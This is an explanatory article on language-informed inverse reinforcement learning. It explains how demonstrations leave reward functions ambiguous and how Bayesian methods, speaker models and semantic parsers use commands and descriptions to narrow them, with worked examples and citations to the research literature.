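# Language-informed inverse reinforcement learning: using descriptions and commands to infer reward functions

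## Why do demonstrations alone not settle what someone wants?

Language-informed inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from their behaviour and their words. The methods represent what the person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number. They extend ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses behaviour alone. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, and observing more behaviour often does not resolve the ambiguity.

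### The inverse problem

In reinforcement learning an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, tries to accumulate as much reward as it can. The standard model of its task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, whose total reward is

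R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

An optimal policy is one whose expected total is as high as the MDP allows.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, but not the reward function R. It also has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by someone doing the task. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for finding R and named degeneracy as a key issue in all three cases, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost.

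The main practical reason to infer a reward function is that the agent can use it to work out a new policy when the environment changes. Copying the person's actions would avoid the ambiguity about reward, but those actions may not work in other circumstances. The ambiguity matters because two reward functions that favor the same actions in the original environment may favor different actions in the new one.

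### Rewards that no amount of watching can separate

A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every action optimal. Any other constant reward does the same. Rescaling is another source of ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

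Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), when added to a reward, cancel in pairs along a trajectory. The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies cannot change. Suppose a person carries a cup to a sink. One reward function might give reward only on arrival, while another might also add reward for each step closer and subtract it for each step back. If the extra rewards have the shaping form, the person's best route is the same under both. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such changes preserve the optimal policy,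 and that, apart from positive linear rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the MDP.

Cao and colleagues count how many values in the reward function remain undetermined when the demonstrator randomises over actions and the reward depends on the state and action. With n states and k actions, the reward function contains n × k unknown numbers. The demonstrator's policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one, so n remain free. In a task with 100 states and 4 actions, an observer who knew the exact probability of every action would have only 300 independent numbers to determine 400 unknowns.

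The ambiguity comes from the demonstrations themselves, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable after infinitely many demonstrations, for several models of the demonstrator. They also point out that the ambiguity is often harmless. If the goal is only to find an optimal policy for the same environment, any reward with the same optimal policies will do, including a shaped version of the true reward.

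Rewards that are equivalent in one environment can differ in another. Suppose an action in one building leads to a dry floor or a wet floor with equal chance. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for dry and 0 for wet, so no behaviour in that building can distinguish the two. In a building where the action almost always leads to a wet floor, the first reward still has an expected value of 1, but the second has an expected value close to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any expected values. This particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on the next state.

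### Features that happened to coincide

A more everyday ambiguity arises because a demonstration covers only the situations the demonstrator encountered. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person who shows a robot once how to place a vase at the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, above a cup that was standing there, or anywhere on the table. All of these motives explain the demonstration, but if someone moves the cup, they no longer agree on where the vase should go.

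Much of the IRL literature writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state: R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …, where each φ is a feature and each w its weight. Let φ₁ be "in the centre" and φ₂ be "above the cup". If the two features have the same value in every state of the training scene, their weights affect the reward there only through the sum w₁ + w₂. The data may determine this sum precisely without showing how it is split between the weights. When a feature such as "above the cup" accompanies the behaviour but isn't what the person wants, machine learning researchers call the correlation spurious.

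Skilled demonstrators make the reward harder to infer in one respect. Someone who always acts optimally may never enter large parts of the environment, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those unvisited states is almost unconstrained, because the data imply only that going there was not worth it.

### A model of imperfect choice

People do not act optimally all the time, and a learner that assumed they did would have to treat every slip as a preference. Most modern IRL therefore uses a noisily rational model, in which better trajectories are more probable but worse ones still occur:

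p(trajectory | R) = exp(β × total reward) / Z.

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (Where chance affects the next state, the transition probabilities come in as further factors.)

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly rewards influence a person's choices. If the total rewards of two routes differ by 1, the person picks the better route with a probability of 50 per cent at β = 0, 73 per cent at β = 1 and over 99 per cent at β = 5. A single detour is therefore strong evidence that something on the direct route is bad if β is high, but hardly any evidence if β is low. Only the product of β and the rewards affects the predictions, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged.

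Under this model, the all-zero reward would make all trajectories equally likely, so it becomes very improbable when a person keeps taking the same route. The model still cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, because shaping adds the same constant to the total reward of every trajectory from a given start, and that constant cancels against Z. Nor does it resolve the tie between the centre and the cup. The model also treats human error as random, whereas lack of willpower and lack of foresight produce systematic errors. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or noisily rational in the exact way this model assumes.

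Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fits a reward under this model. They started from a different question, which was how a learner should choose among the many probability distributions over paths that reproduce the average feature totals in the demonstrations, such as the average number of motorway miles per trip. They chose the distribution with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that favours no path beyond what matching those averages requires, and it has the exponential form above. Their formula has no separate β; the overall size of the feature weights has the same effect. The learner then uses maximum likelihood to find the weights w that give the recorded demonstrations the highest probability. With those weights, the model's expected feature totals equal the demonstrated ones.

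Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network's over 300,000 segments as the states. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most probable route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for a fastest-route rule and 77.3 per cent for a rival IRL model that assigns probabilities to single actions. The advantage over the rival model is small but statistically significant. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called a later refinement that properly handles chance in the environment the most popular formulation of IRL.

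The maximum-entropy principle determines which distribution over paths to use, but it leaves the reward behind that distribution ambiguous. When two features always coincide, every split of the weight between them gives the demonstrations the same likelihood, so the split that the algorithm returns depends on where the optimisation started and on any added penalty for large weights. The algorithm returns a point estimate, which is a single reward function with no record of the others that fitted equally well.

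### Keeping the alternatives

Bayesian IRL keeps that record. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical IRL problem holds too little information for a single answer, and illustrated this with an MDP of four states in which a high reward at any one of three states explains the same policy. They proposed to return a probability distribution over reward functions. By Bayes' rule,

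p(R | demonstrations) ∝ p(demonstrations | R) × p(R).

The prior p(R) is the belief about the reward before any evidence. The likelihood p(demonstrations | R) is the probability of the behaviour if R were the true reward, and the posterior p(R | demonstrations) is the belief after seeing that behaviour. Under this likelihood, the person is noisily rational in choosing each action, meaning that an action's probability grows exponentially with the total reward the person can expect from taking it and then acting optimally.

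The vase example illustrates the rule with made-up numbers. Suppose the table has ten places, and one of them is both the centre and the place above the cup. Each acceptable place has a reward of 1 and every other place has a reward of 0, β is 3, and the three motives are equally likely at the start. If the person wants the vase either in the centre or above the cup, the chance of choosing that place is e³ / (e³ + 9), about 69 per cent. If any place will do, the chance is 10 per cent.

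| What the person wants | Prior | After one demonstration | After a second, same layout | After a second, cup moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the centre | 33% | 47% | 49% | 93% |
| Vase above the cup | 33% | 47% | 49% | 5% |
| Vase anywhere on the table | 33% | 7% | 1% | 2% |

Repeating the demonstration in the same layout nearly rules out "anywhere", but no number of repetitions would help to choose between the centre and the cup. Both rewards make those demonstrations equally likely, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays the same as in the prior. In the last column, the person again puts the vase in the centre, but the cup is now elsewhere, and one such demonstration nearly settles the choice in favour of the centre.

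With three candidate rewards, the sum can be done by hand. A real reward function assigns a number to each state, so there are too many possible functions to enumerate. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of reward functions so that the time spent at each is proportional to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, starts at a random reward function and proposes a small change. It accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new reward's probability divided by the old one's. Because the algorithm uses only this ratio, it doesn't need the normalising constant, which is hard to compute.

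The likelihood is slow to compute because judging a candidate reward requires finding the best behaviour under it. PolicyWalk reduces this computation by keeping the current optimal policy and updating it only when a proposed reward makes another action better. In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir recovered rewards closer to the true ones, and better policies, than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler with a much simpler computation at each step, which also handles continuous state spaces.

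In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) used samples from a posterior distribution over reward functions to put a high-confidence upper limit on how much worse a robot's policy might be than the best policy for the person's unknown reward. If this limit is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

### The case for adding a sentence

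More demonstrations help if they are the right ones. Cao and colleagues prove that observing someone pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can identify that reward up to a constant. Brown and colleagues had the robot pick the situation where its current policy risked the greatest loss and ask the person what to do there.

However, this takes effort, because someone has to rearrange the table and repeat the task for every pair of features that might have coincided. Brown and colleagues also observe that people find it hard to know which demonstrations would be informative to a robot. Saying "the vase goes in the middle" conveys in a few words what the demonstration with the moved cup showed. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that language is often a more natural way for people to communicate goals. The command "go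 to the fruit bowl" names the same goal in every house, although the route differs in each.

Language can be ambiguous too. "The middle" doesn't specify how far off-centre is still acceptable, which the demonstration can help clarify. Bayes' rule can combine the two by treating the sentence as further evidence about R. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two sources distinguishes some rewards that the other cannot, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone.

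## How does a sentence narrow the set of possible rewards?

People who want different things tend to say different things, so a learner can treat a person's words as evidence alongside the person's actions. Let D stand for the demonstrations and u for an utterance, which is anything the person says or writes to the learner, whether a command, a description or feedback. Given both, the learner's belief about the reward function R is

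p(R | D, u) ∝ p(R) × p(D | R) × p(u | R, D).

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds under any assumptions about people and language. The sign ∝ means that we have left out the division by p(D, u), which is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one. We need assumptions to specify the three factors. Two of them, the prior p(R) and the likelihood of the actions p(D | R), are the factors of Bayesian IRL. The third, p(u | R, D), is the probability that a person who wants R and has given the demonstrations D would choose the words u.

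Only the ratios of that factor between rewards matter. Suppose people who want a vase in the centre of a table would say "in the middle" ten times as often as people who want it above the cup. Hearing "in the middle" then multiplies the odds of the centre over the spot above the cup by ten.

### A block and two rooms

The numbers in this example are invented. A house has a blue room and a green room, each with a block in it. A person shows a robot where to go by walking to one of four end points. The robot considers three hypotheses about what the person wants: to be near a block, to be in the blue room, or both. An end point that satisfies the hypothesis has a weight of 8, and any other has a weight of 1. These weights come from the noisily rational model with a reward of 1 for success and β at about 2.1.

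| End point | "Near a block" | "In the blue room" | "Both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blue room, by a block | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B: blue room, no block | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| C: green room, by a block | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| D: green room, no block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ending at A | 8/18 = 0.444 | 8/18 = 0.444 | 8/11 = 0.727 |

The demonstration ends at A, and then the person says "Go by the block."

| | "Near a block" | "In the blue room" | "Both" |
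|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After the demonstration | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 |
| Chance of saying "Go by the block" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| After the demonstration and the sentence | 0.737 | 0.061 | 0.201 |

To get the second row, the robot multiplies each prior by the chance of ending at A, which gives 0.178, 0.178 and 0.145, and divides each product by their total. "Both" gains probability because A is the only end point that satisfies it, which makes ending at A more likely under that reward than under the other two. A second demonstration ending at A would raise "both" further, to 0.401, but would leave "near a block" and "in the blue room" tied, whereas the sentence breaks the tie.

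The chances in the third row don't add up to one, and don't need to, because each belongs to a different hypothesis. A person who wants a block has a 0.4 chance of saying something else. Someone who wants both the block and the blue room says "Go by the block" less often because "Go by the block in the blue room" would express that goal better.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant called CLIPS in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS infers a person's goal, a simple kind of reward function, from their words and actions. On 30 maze puzzles with coloured keys and doors, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions, 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone. On 25 problems in a simulated household, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The researchers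 wrote the problems and varied how much the actions and instructions revealed, so the differences between these figures depend partly on their choices.

People seem to combine instructions and actions in a similar way. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, showed 120 participants animations of a person and a robot working as a team, and also gave half of them the person's opening instruction. Participants who had the instruction guessed the true goal sooner, and the actions then resolved much of the remaining ambiguity. A model that multiplied a prior by the likelihoods of the instruction and the actions gave answers that correlated closely with the participants' answers (R = 0.96).

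### When the words depend on the demonstration

A common simplification replaces p(u | R, D) with p(u | R). *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) multiplies the probabilities of a person's signals in this way, on the stated assumption that the signals are independent of each other given the reward. Under this assumption, watching the demonstration would not help someone who already knew R predict the words. That is reasonable if the person speaks before demonstrating anything, or is talking about a different occasion.

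The condition fails when a speaker chooses words to complement the demonstration. In the example, the person has just walked into the blue room. If she wants both the room and the block, she may think the room is obvious and mention only the block. Suppose this raises the chance of "Go by the block" under "both" from 0.2 to 0.5. The final probabilities become 0.567 for "near a block", 0.047 for "in the blue room" and 0.386 for "both". A robot that still used 0.2 would be too confident that the room does not matter.

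Narration can also fail the condition in another way. Suppose the person says "I went into the blue room and stopped by the block", and would have said this after that walk no matter what she wanted. Then p(u | R, D) is the same for every R and drops out of the rule. A robot that had a clear view of the walk learns nothing more about the reward from the sentence, and if it treats the sentence as independent evidence, it counts the same walk twice. But real narrators leave most things out, and what they mention may depend on what they want.

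Some evidence suggests that speakers adapt to what the listener has seen. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), people used chat to teach a partner which objects in a game were valuable. Teachers who shared the learner's view of the objects mostly described visual features. When the learner could see less, teachers relied instead on the objects' positions and the player's earlier actions. Interpreting a phrase such as "the one you just took" requires knowing what the player did.

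Words and actions can also be linked through a plan. A person who intends to fetch the red key will both walk towards it and talk about it, so the two are not independent even when the goal is known. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat the plan as another unknown. For each candidate plan, they multiply the probability of the words by the probability of the actions.

The decision to speak may itself carry information about the reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has implicitly decided not to correct it or talk to it, and they call this decision between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice". A full likelihood for an utterance would therefore include the probability that the person speaks at all.

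A more elaborate model of the speaker is not always better. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compared robots that assumed people were just doing the task with robots that assumed people were choosing demonstrations to teach the robot. The robots that assumed teaching did poorly when people were just doing the task, and did no better than the others even when people were teaching. The experiment used demonstrations, not sentences, but a model of cooperative speech could fail in the same way.

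### Four roles for language

Researchers have used language in reward inference to select a reward, shift the prior over rewards, provide evidence through a speaker model, or mark which features are relevant.

Selection is the simplest method. A program maps the sentence to one reward function, or uses a language-conditioned reward, which is a single function that takes the sentence as an input. Under the joint rule, the selected reward has a likelihood of 1 and all others have 0. "Go by the block" would make "near a block" certain, and the person's walk into the blue room could no longer affect the answer. Demonstrations still matter during training, when the program learns which reward goes with which sentence. Selection works well if commands are complete and unambiguous, but the program cannot recover from a wrong choice.

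When language shifts the prior, the learner updates its belief about R on hearing the sentence and then watches the demonstration. If the sentence and demonstration are independent given R, the order makes no difference. In the example, the sentence alone changes the prior from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.067 and 0.133, and the demonstration at A then gives the same 0.737, 0.061 and 0.201 as before. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), the posterior distribution over the feature weights after each utterance becomes the prior for the next one.

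A designer can also set the shifted prior directly, by estimating what people who say such a thing usually want, without modelling how they choose their words. Ramachandran and Amir put background knowledge into a prior in this way, though not from language. In simulated adventure games, their prior favoured reward functions that give related values to similar situations, because whether a door is locked doesn't matter once the player has the treasure. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) used a large language model to represent a distribution over preference functions, given a person's comments and rankings of trajectories. If the language model sees the demonstration while it sets the prior, then multiplying by p(D | R) counts the demonstration twice.

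Using a sentence as evidence through a speaker model requires writing down p(u | R, D) itself. This takes a set of alternative sentences, because the probability of one sentence depends on what else the person could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that hears "Do not go into the water" and stands still. Standing still complies with the literal words, but a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so. Similarly, "both" kept a probability of only 0.201 in the block example because a person who wanted both could have used a more exact sentence.

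The speaker model should predict different things for different kinds of sentence. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions from descriptions. An instruction such as "pick the spotted red mushroom" specifies an action only for situations where that mushroom is available. A description such as "blue mushrooms are worth −2" rules out every set of feature weights that gives blue a different value. A listener that takes a description literally therefore gives each reward a likelihood of 1 or 0, but many rewards usually remain possible, whereas selection leaves one.

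A sentence can also identify which features matter and leave their weights to be inferred from the demonstration. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the parts of the robot's surroundings that are relevant to a command. Training then penalises a reward function that changes when the other parts change. In the vase example, the demonstration fixed only the sum of the weights on "in the centre" and "above the cup". If a sentence establishes that the cup is irrelevant, the weight on "above the cup" is zero and the weight on "in the centre" equals the whole sum. The sentence doesn't have to specify the size or sign of that weight.

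The result of a relevance method depends on whether it treats unmentioned features as irrelevant. "Go by the block" establishes that the block matters, which rules out "in the blue room" and leaves "near a block" at 0.55 and "both" at 0.45. If the method also assumes that anything unmentioned is irrelevant, it rules out "both" as well and gives the same result as selection. To reduce the harm when that assumption is wrong, Hwang and colleagues penalise reliance on the unmentioned parts of the scene instead of deleting them from the input, because a wrong deletion would remove useful information entirely.

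### From a belief to an action

The robot now moves to a new house, where it must choose between two blocks. One is close by in the green room. The other is in the blue room, and reaching it lowers the reward by an extra 0.1. Satisfying the person adds 1 to the reward.

If the robot keeps only its most probable hypothesis, "near a block", then either block counts as satisfying the person. The near block, in the green room, scores 1.0 and the far block, in the blue room, scores 0.9, so the robot goes to the green room. If the robot averages over the posterior instead, the near block scores 0.737, the probability that "near a block" is correct, because it fails under the other two hypotheses. The far block satisfies the person under all three, so it scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the robot goes to the blue room. It would make the same choice for any extra penalty below 0.263, the combined probability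 of the other two hypotheses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include a maze with the same structure. A person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The assistant picks the one that leads to both gems the person might want, rather than the one that leads to only one of them. The people who judged the problem also handled it appropriately.

Averaging over the hypotheses requires their rewards to be on a common scale. In the example, success is worth 1 under each hypothesis. If it were worth only 0.3 to a person who wants the blue room or both, the far block would score 0.716 and the near one 0.737, and the robot would go to the green room after all. Demonstrations alone cannot settle this scale, because they cannot separate β from the size of the rewards. A designer who averages must therefore assume something about β or how much each goal is worth.

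### Four tests of full Bayesian inference

The rule and the decision together give four tests of whether a method carries out full Bayesian inference from actions and words:

1. It has an explicit prior over reward functions.
2. It has a likelihood for the person's actions and a likelihood for the person's words.
3. It keeps its uncertainty about both the reward and the meanings of the words.
4. It chooses actions by averaging over that uncertainty.

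A prior has to be explicit because it can determine which reward ends up most probable. If the robot had started with 0.2 for "near a block", 0.2 for "in the blue room" and 0.6 for "both", the same walk and sentence would have left "both" as the most probable reward, at 0.602. Methods without a stated prior may still rely on one. Choi and Kim (2011) showed in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum-entropy IRL gives the same answer as choosing the most probable reward under a uniform prior.

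The likelihood for actions should cover only what the person did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that also counts its own behaviour as evidence. Because it has stood still so far, it concludes that the person must want something that needs no help. A reward function scores trajectories, not sentences, so learning from language requires some form of grounding to link the words to objects, states or features that the learner can detect. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the formalism of Jeon and colleagues to six kinds of feedback, but its "descriptive" feedback consists of a state, an action and a number rather than words. Grounding it only requires finding the matching state and action.

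Grounding can be uncertain too, which is why the third test mentions meanings. If m is a possible meaning of the sentence, then

p(u | R, D) = Σₘ p(u | m, R, D) × p(m | R, D),

where the sum runs over all the meanings. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that "block" means the object in the two rooms. Otherwise the word means something unrelated, and the sentence has a chance of 0.2 under every hypothesis. The likelihoods of "Go by the block" shrink towards each other, from 0.6, 0.05 and 0.2 to 0.52, 0.08 and 0.2, and the probability of "near a block" falls from 0.737 to 0.681.

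CLIPS computes such a sum over the commands an instruction could express, for example one for each red key that "the red key" could refer to. This handles ambiguity in a single use of a phrase. A learner may also be unsure what a word generally means to this speaker, such as how close counts as "by", and would then have to carry that uncertainty from one sentence to the next. Sumers and colleagues note that most models in their tradition, including their own, assume that speaker and listener already share the meanings of words.

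The fourth test is easier to meet than it may seem. A policy's expected total reward is a sum of the rewards of the states, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits that state. Averaging this sum over many reward functions therefore gives the same result as computing it once for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir used this to prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts the result to a newer method. In the house, the mean reward is 1 for the blue-room block and 0.737 for the green-room block, so an ordinary planner that uses these numbers makes the choice that is best on average over the possible rewards.

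Choi and Kim argue against using the posterior mean. In their example, five states form a chain, and the best policy is always to head for the far end. Even with a demonstration of the best action in every state, the mean reward led to a policy that stayed at the near end if it started there, but the single most probable reward led to the correct policy. In their simulated grids, with the same Gaussian prior and the same likelihood, the most probable reward also lost less value than the mean in all four settings where they could run both, although the gap was small in three of them (0.45 against 0.54, for example).

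These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns the average over all the rewards in the posterior. On a single chain with one true reward, either the posterior mean or a point estimate can do better. In the grids, the true rewards came from the prior that the learner used, so an exact mean should have done at least as well as a point estimate in the long run. It probably fell short because the likelihood allowed for mistakes that the simulated expert did not make, the mean was computed from a finite number of samples, and each figure averages only ten sets of training data. Averaging is the right way to act on a posterior, but a badly specified or badly computed posterior can still lead to a worse choice than a good point estimate.

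The theorem also assumes that the robot will learn nothing more before it acts. A robot that can ask "Which room?" may do better than any policy based on its present belief, if asking reduces the reward by less than the mistake it could prevent. CLIPS does not plan such questions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest them as an extension.

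## How can a parser turn a command into a reward function?

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can evaluate. If the expression is true in some states and false in others, it can serve as a reward function that gives 1 where it is true and 0 elsewhere. "Go by the block" becomes a test of whether the robot is near the block, and an ordinary planner finds actions that lead to a state where the test is true. Language plays its selecting role here, because the parser returns one reward function for each command. The main difficulty is training the parser without someone writing out the correct reward function for every sentence.

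Much of the early work used Cleanup World, a simulated floor plan of coloured rooms where an agent can push objects around. Researchers describe it as an object-oriented MDP, whose states are collections of objects (the agent, rooms, chairs, blocks) with attributes such as colour and position. The MDP also includes predicates, which are true-or-false tests on objects. For example, toyIn(t, r) is true if toy t is in room r.

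### Two tasks and six sentences

*Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) combines IRL with a semantic parser and task abstraction, which turns particular goals into reusable ones. The system learns from instructions paired with demonstrations. Given "Push the star into the green room", the parser proposes several logical forms, for instance one in which "push" relates a star to a room and "green" describes the room. Task abstraction uses these forms to select features that might matter, such as whether the star is in the room or whether the agent is touching it. IRL then searches for the feature weights that make the demonstration most probable.

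In an illustration of the design, the weights are 1.91 for the star being in the room, 1.12 for the agent touching the star and 0.80 for the agent being in the room. Because the first weight is the largest, the system would take the star's location as the main goal and store it in a general form, "some toy with property P₁ is in some room with property P₂", which can apply to a house with different toys and rooms. The parser would also use the result to adjust the probabilities of its logical forms.

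Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had not finished implementing this design, so they tested a simpler program called Model 0. It ignores word order and gives each reward function Rⱼ its own probability for every word. For a sentence S with words w₁, w₂ and so on, paired with a demonstrated trajectory T, the probability of each reward function is

Pr(Rⱼ | S, T) ∝ Pr(Rⱼ) × Pr(T | Rⱼ) × Pr(w₁ | Rⱼ) × Pr(w₂ | Rⱼ) × …

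This is the joint rule for actions and words, with the added assumption that the words are independent of the demonstration and of each other once the reward is known.

Model 0 starts with random word probabilities and improves them by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the formula to estimate the reward function for each training pair. The second step counts the words for each reward function again, giving more weight to sentences that probably belong to it. The demonstrations guide these estimates, because a trajectory that ends with the star in the green room makes one reward function much more probable than the other, whatever the word probabilities are.

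The researchers first used IRL to obtain two reward functions, one for taking a star to the green room and one for going to the green room. They then trained Model 0 on three sentences about each task. Model 0 gave the new command "Go to green room" a probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ under the "going" reward and 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ under the "taking the star" reward, a ratio of about 480 to 1. The agent went to the green room.

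The second test command was "Go with the star to green". The ratio dropped to about 25 to 1 but still favoured "going", so the agent left the star behind. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues explain that the model gives too much weight to frequent words, in this case "go", and ignores how the words fit together. Two test sentences are too few to measure the model's accuracy, but this failure would be hard to avoid for any model that only counts words.

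### Commands as a translation problem

Model 0 also cannot transfer what it learns about "green" from one task to the next, because every reward function has separate word probabilities. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2015) used demonstrations to train a system that could carry out commands in new environments. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* describes this method as machine translation into logical predicates, which also serve as the reward function.

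The method goes back to a technical report, *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014), which combined a probabilistic model of tasks with two alternative language models and tested both on commands from a user study. MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014) built on that model in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*. Their version has three layers:

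- A lifted task is a reward function with blanks in it, which a designer supplies. One example gives a reward of 1 if object ?o is in room ?r.
- A grounded task fills the blanks with actual objects, such as the yellow chair and the red room.
- Binding constraints are properties that the chosen objects must have, such as isYellow(?o) and isRed(?r).

In a house with three rooms and two chairs, "take an object to a room" has six possible groundings and "go to a room" has three. The model gives each of the two lifted tasks a prior probability of 1/2 and divides it equally among that task's groundings. Each way of taking a chair to a room therefore has a prior of 1/12, and each room to visit has a prior of 1/6.

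To interpret a command, the program writes the lifted task and its constraints as a string of tokens, such as "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room". (Chairs belong to the class "block" here.) It then uses IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s, to compute how probable the English command is as a translation of the string m:

Pr(command | m) ∝ ∏ᵢ Σⱼ a(j | i) × t(wordᵢ | tokenⱼ).

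Here t is the probability that a token produces a particular word, and a is the probability that the word in position i comes from the token in position j, given the lengths of the command and the string. The product runs over the words of the command and the sum over the tokens. By Bayes' rule, the program can then work backwards to the grounded task:

Pr(t | e, s) ∝ Σₗ Pr(l | s) Pr(t | s, l) Σ꜀ Pr(c | s, l, t) Pr(e | l, c),

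where t now stands for the grounded task, e for the English command, s for the initial state, l for the lifted task and c for the constraints. A string that includes isYellow can only support tasks that use a yellow object. If "yellow" is a likely translation of isYellow and of little else, hearing the word shifts probability towards moving the yellow chair.

IRL supplies the training signal. The technical report models behaviour as coming from the optimal policy for the intended task, so the program can infer a probability for each grounded task from a recorded trajectory. This is equivalent to Bayesian IRL with a finite list of candidate rewards. EM then trains the translation model on the possible strings, each weighted by its probability.

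One demonstration may leave little doubt that the goal was to move the yellow chair to the red room, but it can't show which word means "yellow" and which means "chair". To learn that, the program has to compare commands. If people also ask for yellow bags and blue chairs, "yellow" keeps appearing with isYellow while the other tokens change.

*Training an Agent* replaces the demonstrations with a human trainer's rewards and punishments. With the experiment's settings, each reward multiplied the odds of a task for which the agent's action was optimal by nine, relative to a task for which it wasn't. Giving no feedback left the odds unchanged. One trainer, a member of the research team, first gave four commands to go to coloured rooms and then three to move an object to a room. The agent interpreted all three moving commands correctly before receiving any feedback on them. The task was made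 easier because each scene contained only one movable object and the agent already knew the colours of the rooms.

MacGlashan and colleagues report that the model trained from demonstrations worked in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those in training. A reward for having the chair in the red room depends only on where the chair is, so each robot can plan its own way to move it there.

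### Building a reward from the words of a command

A designer still has to write the lifted tasks in advance. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, 2018) instead assembles each reward function from the meanings of the words and phrases in the command. It describes earlier systems, including the 2015 one, as requiring training commands paired with complete reward functions. That seems inconsistent with the 2015 paper, which describes learning from demonstrations. The clearer advance is that the 2018 parser can build nested descriptions, such as "the room that the block is in", without a prewritten template for them.

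Each reward function has a set of goal states, G. The reward is 1 in any state in G and 0 in any other, and the task ends when the robot reaches a state in G. The parser must turn the command into an expression that is true in exactly the states in G.

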